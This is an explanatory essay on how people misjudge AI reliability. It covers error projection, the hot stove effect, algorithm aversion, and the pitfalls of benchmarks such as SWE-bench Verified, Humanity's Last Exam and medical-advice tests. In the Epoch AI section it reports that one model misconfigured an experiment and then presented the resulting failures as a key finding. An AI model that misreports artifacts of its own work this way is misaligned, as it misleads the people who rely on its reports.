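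The results may differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's partly because participants saw successes as well as failures. All watched the tool attempt the same ten diagrams, so those who saw it fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. Under human projection, the successes should partly offset the failures. In the job candidate example, an easy failure favours "weak" by 4 to 1 and a hard success favours "strong" by 3 to 1, which leaves odds of 4 to 3 for "weak". A hard failure favours "weak" by 2 to 1 and an easy success favours "strong" by 3 to 2, which leaves the same odds.

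The two results match exactly because the example follows the Rasch model, the simplest standard model used for school tests, in which the estimate of ability depends only on the number of correct answers. People could therefore fully assume that tasks that are harder for humans are also harder for AI, and still bid the same amount in both groups. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, people saw only one answer before revising their prediction. In the parenting experiment, both groups saw the same successes, so nothing offset the effect of the stranger errors.

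Bids are also a crude measure. For someone who doesn't mind risk, each cent corresponds to 2 percentage points in the chance of success. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, a range that includes the effect of about 5 points that Dreyfuss and Raux found for failures in mathematics. Bids changed little in response to anything in the experiment, falling by the equivalent of only 12 points as the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%.

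Another explanation, suggested by Anthis and colleagues, is that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. Here the pattern was easy to spot because the tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and participants saw them in order of difficulty. Errors in professional work seldom follow such a clear pattern.

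Familiarity with AI may also matter. Raux predicted that people who knew AI well would project less. In Anthis and colleagues' data, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while the others did not. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating. Easy errors had no clear effect on bids overall, but they lowered participants' general expectations of AI in a questionnaire.

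The experiments provide stronger evidence of human projection when people see a single answer than when they see a balanced set of trials. A professional who sees one absurd mistake online is in much the same position as the participants who saw one mathematics answer. Someone who tries ten varied tasks and records every result has some protection against this projection.

### Consultants and a task that looked suitable

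None of these participants were professionals judging their own field. The consultants in an older experiment were closer to that position. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 creative and marketing tasks that suited the model, those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher.

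The other part of the experiment used a business case that combined a spreadsheet with interview notes. The researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would be likely to get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers found that the limit of the model's abilities was not obvious even to highly skilled workers.

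The researchers picked a task on which AI would fail, so the drop of about 19 percentage points doesn't measure how often professionals make this mistake. It also doesn't separate poor prediction from poor checking. Some consultants may have wrongly expected GPT-4 to handle the case, while others may have had no firm expectation and missed the error in a persuasive answer. Current models might well solve this case. The experiment is still useful evidence that experts in a subject don't automatically know where AI fails in it.

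### Exams made for people

Formal tests also rely on human patterns. An exam covers a tiny fraction of what a student should know, and it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions can reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues formalize this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They call a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. A keystone is a valid test for AI if AI misunderstands the concept only in the ways people do. If a model can misunderstand it in some other way, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still fail when it has to use the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages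 of Russian legend.

Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to use a concept they had defined correctly, they misclassified examples about 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also failed 40% of the time when writing their own example and 40% of the time when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

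The study's weak point is its comparison with people. Many students can recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers argued that people who understood the concepts would have done better than the models, but they based this on examples of the models' failures rather than a test of human participants. When they required several correct classifications as well as the definition, models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer further questions correctly. Newer models probably fail less often, but the logical point doesn't depend on the failure rate.

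The objection applies to benchmarks and spot-checks alike. A benchmark built from law exams relies on the fact that people who pass them can usually do legal work. A lawyer who asks a model to explain a legal doctrine, likes the answer and then lets it draft a contract relies on the same fact. Benchmarks contain far more questions, but adding exam questions doesn't show whether a model that passes can do legal work. Experts' interviewing skill may even mislead them, because they have learned which questions expose weak human candidates, and those questions may not reveal an AI system's weaknesses.

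As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of the other questions on that exam right. But the score may not predict how well the model does on a different kind of task. A lawyer who wants to use a model for contract work should therefore test it on contracts drawn at random from past work.

### Testing each kind of task

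*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether models can predict which tasks they can do, and found that the models of the time were overconfident. They remained overconfident even after the researchers showed them records of their own successes and failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. Newer models may predict their own performance better, but a tester should check their predictions against results before relying on them.

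A safer approach is to keep a separate estimate for each kind of task. An accountant who judges the AI separately on invoices, forecasts and tax puzzles can delegate one kind of task and keep another. A third of the participants who worked with Morgan missed this kind of split. Writing down a prediction for each kind of task before testing it also makes human projection easier to notice, because the accountant can see where the predictions were wrong.

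Estimating an AI's reliability separately for each kind of task takes more trials. Five attempts at each of six kinds of task make 30 trials, and even then, an AI that fails at one kind 10% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five attempts at it.

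## Why early verdicts persist

An accountant who has tested an AI system on invoices, forecasts and tax puzzles will probably keep using it only for the tasks it did well. That is sensible, but later experience will then correct only some of the mistakes in the first estimates. If the system did well on invoices by luck, the accountant will find out when it handles next month's invoices. But if it did badly on forecasts by chance, the accountant won't find out, because they will have stopped asking it for forecasts.

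*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001), a paper about organisations, showed that anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky or new ones. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review of later research, gives the example of restaurants. People return to the ones they like and avoid those where they had a bad meal, so a good restaurant may permanently lose a customer after one bad night.

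### A tool that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a tool gets 90% of tasks right. Each user tries it on three tasks and stops using it if any answer is wrong. Those who see three correct answers try it on 30 more. In the end, each user believes the tool's true success rate is the one they saw.

| First three trials | Share of users | Further trials | Average final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 72.9% | 30 | 91% |
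| Two correct | 24.3% | None | 67% |
| One correct | 2.7% | None | 33% |
| None correct | 0.1% | None | 0% |

After the first three trials, users' average estimate of the tool's reliability is exactly 90%. About 73% of users think the tool is always right, the other 27% think it is right 63% of the time on average, and the two errors cancel out. Over the next 30 trials, the first group's average estimate falls from 100% to about 91%, while the second group's stays at 63%. The overall average therefore falls to 83%, even though nobody has misread a result.

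Hardly anyone in this example holds the average estimate of 83%. Most users' estimates are roughly right and a minority's are far too low, so two colleagues can disagree strongly about the same tool after using it on the same kind of work. If people quit at the first wrong answer instead of finishing their three trials, the average drops further, to 76%, because anyone whose first answer is wrong leaves with an estimate of zero.

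A manager who is keen to adopt the tool might do the opposite, stopping after three correct answers but running 30 more trials after any failure, to give it a fair chance. Managers who did this would overestimate the tool's accuracy, putting it at 97% on average.

The example also assumes that users recognise every wrong answer. If they notice only half of them, the tool appears to be right 95% of the time. About 14% of users then quit, believing on average that it is right 65% of the time, while the rest settle at about 95%. The average belief is 91%, which is almost correct, but only because the underestimate among those who quit offsets the overestimate among those who stay.

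### Fewer trials after a bad start

People don't always give up a tool completely. A lawyer who dislikes the AI assistant in a word processor may still use it now and then. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes people try something less often.

Let u be the true average result, k the number of first trials, x̄₁ their average, and n the number of further trials. Once the first results are in, the expected average of all the trials is

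u + k(x̄₁ − u)/(k + n)

The error in the average of the first k trials, x̄₁ − u, shrinks to a fraction k/(k + n) after n more trials. If the first three trials are followed by 30 more, 9% of the error remains, but if they are followed by only one more, 75% remains. If people try a tool more when it starts well, later trials correct overestimates more than underestimates, so the final average tends to be too low.

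Denrell's theorem has three conditions. The trials must be independent and come from the same distribution, so the tool can't change between trials. Everyone must make at least one further trial. The number of further trials must rise strictly with the first average; if it falls instead, the final average tends to be too high. The users who quit in the example made no further trials, so the older theory of outright avoidance describes them better. If each of them made one more trial, the overall average belief would rise only from 83% to 85%.

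Denrell also showed that most people's estimates, not just the average estimate, end up too low if the possible results form a symmetrical distribution with a single peak at the true value. In one of his examples, results vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner takes two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Their final estimates average −0.14, and 59% are below zero. Trial results for success rates near 90% are not symmetrical, because a short trial can overstate the rate by at most ten points but understate it by far more, which is why a minority in the tool example have very large errors.

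### Users who allow for small samples

A careful user would judge a tool as a Bayesian learner does, by combining trial results with what they already had reason to expect. Suppose a user's knowledge of similar tools is worth ten trials with nine successes. If the new tool succeeds in two of three trials, the user's estimate of its reliability is (9 + 2)/(10 + 3), or about 85%, rather than the 67% observed in those three trials.

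Denrell found that Bayesian learners who make fewer trials after a bad start are still right on average, provided their starting expectations match how common good and bad tools really are. But most of them can still end up with estimates below their starting average. Denrell proved this for cases where the results and the starting expectations both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and the number of further trials rises strictly with the first estimate. In simulations where learners made two trials, then ten more after a good start or one more after a bad one, 53% finished below the starting average, or 58% when results were noisier. The overall average stays correct because learners with low estimates have seen little evidence and so stay close to the starting average, while some of those with high estimates move far above it.

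Allowing for small samples therefore makes the underestimates much smaller but doesn't remove the tendency. Some people who quit may also be right to do so. In the tool example, the 90% was the same for everyone, but a real tool suits some people's work better than others', and somebody who has just seen it fail has some reason to think it doesn't suit theirs well.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

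The hot stove effect can occur even if nobody overreacts to a mistake, but more people will quit if they do overreact. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants, some in a university laboratory and others on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

In the first study, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

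People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Their average confidence in it was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes barely affected their confidence in themselves. Betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, while betting on their own forecasts would have earned only $1.38.

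The other studies had similar results. In one, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons.

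The participants had good reason to lower their opinion of the model, but they were wrong to bet on a forecaster who was even worse. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means that fewer than a fifth of them were off by no more than five percentiles. The experiments also used simple statistical models whose errors appeared on the screen as numbers, whereas chatbot users often don't notice errors and so aren't put off by them.

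### Replications, failures and meta-analyses

Later studies have found the same reaction, but not under all conditions. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of research on forecasting software, cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err. The review suggests that people expect too much of algorithms at first and doubt that algorithms can learn from mistakes. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the aversion disappeared when the AI's visible error was small enough, or the human forecaster's was large enough.

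In the laboratory experiments of *When Algorithms Err* (2023), an early error caused a large and lasting fall in reliance, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. A professional whose first question to a chatbot goes badly is in a similar situation. But the timing stopped mattering when users had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. Chatbot users have a lot of control, since they can reword a request or keep only part of an answer, so the result may apply to them only weakly.

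Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, did not find the expected reaction. In their 2022 experiment, 87 people in Britain decided how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each of ten rounds, they forecast the water level, saw advice from an "algorithm" or an "expert", and could then revise their forecast. Both advisers gave identical numbers. The first advice was so bad that following it cost 30% of a participant's starting money, and the rest was good.

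The bad advice did not turn people against the algorithm more than against the expert. Over the following rounds, they increased their use of the algorithm's advice faster than their use of the expert's. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest aversion. The design also prevented the hot stove effect, because participants saw the advice in every round and could not opt out, whereas a disappointed professional can close the chatbot and see no more answers. If the finding holds more widely, it suggests that people can recover from a bad start as long as they keep seeing new results.

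Most of these participants were members of the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with a sample from West Point, the American military academy, and found that the two groups failed to follow correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% and 44.4%, so military training made little difference to this form of aversion. The experiment did not test how either group reacted after seeing the AI make a mistake.

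Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find that attitudes to AI depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 meta-analysis that found people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the task needs personal treatment. MIT Sloan cites stock forecasting as a task for which people readily turn to AI.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that consumers were averse to AI by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, if one person rated an AI option and another rated the human alternative, the human option would be rated higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The researchers also argue that consumer resistance is changing quickly and often depends on how a study measures it.

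These averages cover attitudes to AI in general, so they can't show whether people overreact to errors. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, even repeated failures lowered people's bids for the tool only moderately. Together, the experiments suggest that many people rely less on a system after seeing it make early errors, but not that most people stop using it after one error.

### One chatbot and AI in general

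A bad trial would do more damage if it turned people against every AI system. To study this, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned some of their 220 participants to a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). They ran the study in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot.

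The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and made them enjoy it more, but also made them more critical and realistic about its abilities. It had little effect on their views of other kinds of AI. They became less afraid of familiar uses such as medical AI, but not of more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

If a disappointing chatbot affects people's views of that chatbot more than their views of AI, they may still give a different product a fair trial. But the experiment measured feelings, and people may carry estimates of success rates from one system to another more easily than feelings. They also may not see a new version sold under the same name as a different system.

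### When the system changes

Even an accurate verdict goes out of date. Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks in January and correctly finds that a model gets 60% of them right. In June the developer replaces it with one that gets 85% right. By July the verdict is 25 points too low. The margin of error calculated in January does not account for the change, and running more tasks in January would not have prevented the error.

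The hot stove effect makes this worse, because people who quit using a tool are the least likely to notice when it improves. In the earlier example, suppose a new version raises the tool's success rate from 90% to 97%. People who kept using it will see the improvement in their daily work. Those who quit still estimate the success rate at 63% on average, so their error grows from 27 points to 34.

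Doubting that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes can mislead users when developers keep replacing models. A chatbot may repeat an error however often a user corrects it, so the user reasonably concludes that it doesn't learn, but the next version may not make the error.

Favourable verdicts also go out of date, since an update can make a product worse. People who still use the product can discover this, but only if they keep checking its answers.

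### Donald Knuth's two trials

The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has documented two encounters with AI almost three years apart. He describes the first on his website (Knuth, 2023). In April 2023, he thought of 20 questions while cycling home and asked a graduate student to put them to ChatGPT. Most of them tested different skills. They included how many chapters a novel has, whether the NASDAQ would rise on a Saturday, and a request for a sentence made only of five-letter words.

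Knuth called the answers "extremely impressive" and thought the prose better than almost anything people write. He also found serious errors. The model gave a confident but almost entirely wrong account of the novel's chapters, and failed to account for the stock market being closed on Saturdays. He decided to leave such research to others and spend his own time on "concepts that are authentic and trustworthy".

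The trial was out of date from the start. The student told Knuth about a paper on GPT-4, which did even better than the version the student could use. A month later, the physicist Stephen Wolfram gave GPT-4 a programming question that Knuth had asked him, and Knuth added to his page that GPT-4 "gave the best possible answer".

In February 2026, Knuth had been working for several weeks on a problem about routes through a network. The network has m³ points arranged in a cube, with three one-way links leaving each point. For every m above 2, the task is to divide all the links into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. After 31 attempts over about an hour, the model found a construction for odd values of m. Stappers checked it for every odd m from 3 to 101, and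 Knuth then proved it always works.

In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) wrote that he would have to "revise [his] opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days". He didn't say what his new opinion would be, but he called the result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

The two trials can't be used to measure how much AI improved, because the questions were completely different. The second is also better evidence of capability than of reliability. Stappers had to restart the model after errors and repeatedly remind it to record its progress, and it got stuck on even values of m. Within days, another of Knuth's friends, Ho Boon Suan, got a construction for even values from 8 upwards from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and then a proof that it works from GPT-5.4 Pro.

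Knuth heard about the second trial because a friend had tried a problem he cared about. He had not planned it as a retest of his earlier opinion. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research on Denrell's website, notes that other people can break the bias by exposing someone to things they would otherwise avoid. In an experiment by Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider, knowing that peers had used an algorithm successfully made people more willing to adopt it. A professional whose colleagues have all given up on AI will have fewer chances of this kind.

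One person's case can't show how often professionals hold outdated views. A survey to measure that would have to ask people which version they last tried, when they tried it, and how reliable they think AI is now. Researchers could then run the current version on the same kind of work and compare its success rate with those estimates.

### Fixing the number of trials and the date of the next test

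Denrell points out that the bias from a bad start would not arise if people decided in advance how many trials to run. In the tool example, the average belief was exactly 90% when everyone had run three trials. Luck still affected individual estimates, since 27% of users rated the tool far too low at that point and the rest thought it never failed. The number of trials therefore has to be large as well as fixed. If everyone runs 20 trials, the chance that a tool with 90% accuracy gets two-thirds or fewer of them right is about 1 in 400.

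Requiring 20 trials before judging a tool means people spend longer on bad ones. A tool that is right only half the time has an 87.5% chance of making a mistake within three trials, and anyone who quits by then avoids at least 17 more. Denrell and March warned that protecting against rejecting good options too early also makes people more likely to persist with poor ones. An office can limit the damage by running the trials on past work whose correct answers it already has, so that a failure wastes only time.

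Wald's sequential test also stops at a point that depends on the results, but its calculated risk of choosing wrongly between two levels of reliability accounts for this. The share of successes at that point is still a biased estimate of the true rate, so a fixed number of trials is better for estimating that rate.

A later retest can correct both an unlucky start and an outdated verdict. If everyone who quit the 90% tool came back for ten more trials, their average estimate of its reliability would rise from 63% to 84%. If the developer has replaced the model in the meantime, users should start a new count. If the new version is right 97% of the time, ten new trials would give an estimate of 97% on average, but adding them to an old result of two out of three would lower that average to about 90%.

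The tester should set a retest date when recording the first verdict, because someone who has given up on a tool has little reason to think of it again. The tester might write "test again on 1 June or when the next major version comes out, whichever is sooner". Favourable verdicts also need a retest date, as does any office rule based on an old trial. The retest should use the same number of tasks as before, drawn at random from recent work, with a few of the original tasks included to show whether the system has changed.

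## Where benchmarks mislead and how to combine them with personal trials

A new model's benchmark score can differ from its success rate in a tester's office for reasons other than chance, because the benchmark uses someone else's tasks and rules. Still, looking up the score instead of running a scheduled retest would save effort, and the score is free and covers far more tasks than one person could run.

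### Remembered answers and faulty keys

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, raises the score without making the model more useful. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and gets the rest right at a rate r, it scores

c + (1 − c)r

With r at 60% and c at 25%, the score is 70%. An office whose files have never been online will see the 60%.

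SWE-bench Verified is exposed to this problem because the original fixes are public. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the benchmark as 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model succeeds if its change to the code passes a set of tests. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) showed models only the problem report, without the project's code, and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. File names may be easier to guess in some projects than in others, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 23-point gap.

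A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because it marks correct answers as wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests now limit SWE-bench Verified as a measure of the best models (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark), the tests rejected code that worked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can demand details that the problem report never mentions. A model can pass such a test only by guessing or remembering those details, so near the top of the scale a higher score may partly measure memory.

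A benchmark's scoring rules affect its results even when the answer key is right. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation, tested chatbots on questions about voting in the 2026 US midterm elections. Its report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but that only 12% could seriously mislead a voter. Most of the other flawed answers were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. The success rate is therefore 71% if every flawed answer counts as a failure, or 88% if only the seriously misleading ones do. A reader who mainly worries about people turning up on the wrong day needs the second figure.

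### Questions that earlier models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Its designers tested each proposed question on leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rejected any the models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed and human reviewers then examined.

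Low initial scores were therefore inevitable, and they don't indicate how often a model would fail a chemist's ordinary questions. The filter can also distort comparisons. If two models are equally good but make different mistakes, and the designers drop every question the first answers correctly, the second will look much better.

Filtering a benchmark to keep only the questions a model appears to fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the proposed questions have a wrong key and the model correctly answers 80% of the rest. The sound questions it fails make up 19% of the original pool (0.95 × 20%). Nearly all the questions with a wrong key also look like failures, so they add about another 5%. About 5 of every 24 remaining questions, or 21%, then have a wrong key.

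Errors in the answer key may have caused Humanity's Last Exam to mark correct answers wrong. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. After their own review, the exam's organisers put the figure nearer 18%. Even at that rate, an excellent chemist would lose many points for correct answers.

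### Single attempts and selected results

Testers often run each benchmark task only once, which leaves the score partly to chance. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) instead ran models three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. It therefore failed one task all three times, and its other two failures came from one or two other tasks, leaving 18 or 19 tasks that it solved on every attempt.

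With one attempt per task, the same model could have scored as low as 86% or as high as 95%. Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 58 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 57, so a single round could easily have ranked the three models differently. Fable 5.1 was also cheaper than Opus 5, at $75 for all 63 runs compared with $120.

Developers can exploit chance by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, under rules that let companies choose which scores to publish. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. But if 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the highest rating will be about ten points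 too high on average.

A developer can also choose a flattering comparison. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, objected to a chart that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. In the chart, Astra scored 99.9% on a test of interactive reasoning with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models ran under less favourable conditions. MindStudio accepted that the setup might be fair if OpenAI's products work that way, so the score may be a reasonable guide to the product but a poor measure of how much the model has improved.

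### Benchmarks of professional work

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure. This is hard to achieve for something as broad as professional work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three attempts: GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI systems with better scores to be more useful. But the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

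GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give very different impressions. GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, the newer GPT-5.5 did work as good as a paid professional's in only 6.3% of cases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. Both benchmarks had people judge the AI's work against a professional's. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since the freelance projects include architecture, animation and audio. The more useful benchmark is the one closer to the reader's own work, such as GDPval for an accountant or the index for an architect.

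Some benchmark designers deliberately limit the kinds of work they test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for tracking the best models' progress, but a town clerk would learn little from the results.

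Averaging many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either. Epoch AI combines them into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall figure would pick GPT-6 Astra, even though it scores lower on software engineering.

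### Epoch AI grades its own work

Epoch AI has compared its index with results on tasks from its own office. After Anson Ho's three failed trials in February 2026, his colleagues made such trials a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which staff graded AI by the standards they apply to employees. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

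For each task, the researchers wrote a rubric, a list of requirements that a good employee's work should meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if the work met every requirement, so 65% is not the share of tasks the models completed. If a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each of a task's 20 requirements, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time.

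The faults also differed in importance. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who trusted that finding would have been worse off than one with no report, however many other requirements the report met. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics, produced a chart with far too much information.

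Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

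An office choosing between the two models would learn more from the 17-point gap than from the tie, if its work resembles Epoch's. The main weakness is the small number of tasks. If the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would include zero. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, so the order isn't the same for all professional work.

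The failure on every task also calls for some caution. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the office now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the remaining tasks then understate how much of the office's work AI can do.

### Code that passed the tests

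In a larger study of programming, human reviewers applied a stricter standard than the automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough for the projects it was meant for. METR hired four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of its 500 tasks. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

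The maintainers did not know who had written each change. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

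Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. An office that sends AI's first drafts straight to a strict reviewer should plan with the unadjusted rate, since its reviewer will be just as strict. The adjustment is more useful for judging code quality, although it isn't a fair comparison with human programmers, because the human fixes had already been through review, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

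The tests evidently reject some code that works and pass some that maintainers would refuse. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests. When it checked this on a sample of failed changes covering 27 tasks, it found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI had found many more faulty tests, but it looked specifically at tasks that models often failed. For the models and projects METR studied, the benchmark overall overstated how often maintainers would accept the code.

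METR also found signs that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. That result is weak, because it largely disappears when the comparison includes only the models that were the best of their time.

### Medical advice with a person in between

A benchmark can also leave out the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical cases written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home.

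| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the group without one. Someone who had seen only the models' score of 94.9% would have expected a large benefit.

The conversations suggest why there was none. Some participants left out important symptoms, and participants did not always pick the right condition from the several that the models offered. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain and received opposite advice. Even when each step goes fairly well, the overall result can be poor. If the user describes the case well enough 70% of the time, the model then suggests the right condition 70% of the time, and the user recognises it 70% of the time, the whole process works in only 34%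 of cases. The 70% figures are illustrative, but 34% is close to what happened.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict the failures they saw with real people. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the size of the gap in 2026 is unknown. Doctors would also know which symptoms to mention. The participants were acting out an illness from a page of text, so they may have been less thorough than a worried patient. Even so, the 94.9% was not an estimate of what a member of the public would get from the chatbot.

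### The chatbot people use and the one in the test

Testers often submit questions through a developer interface, which lets a program send a model hundreds of them. The public uses an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, web search and safeguards.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%, so the overall figure describes none of the named chatbots well.

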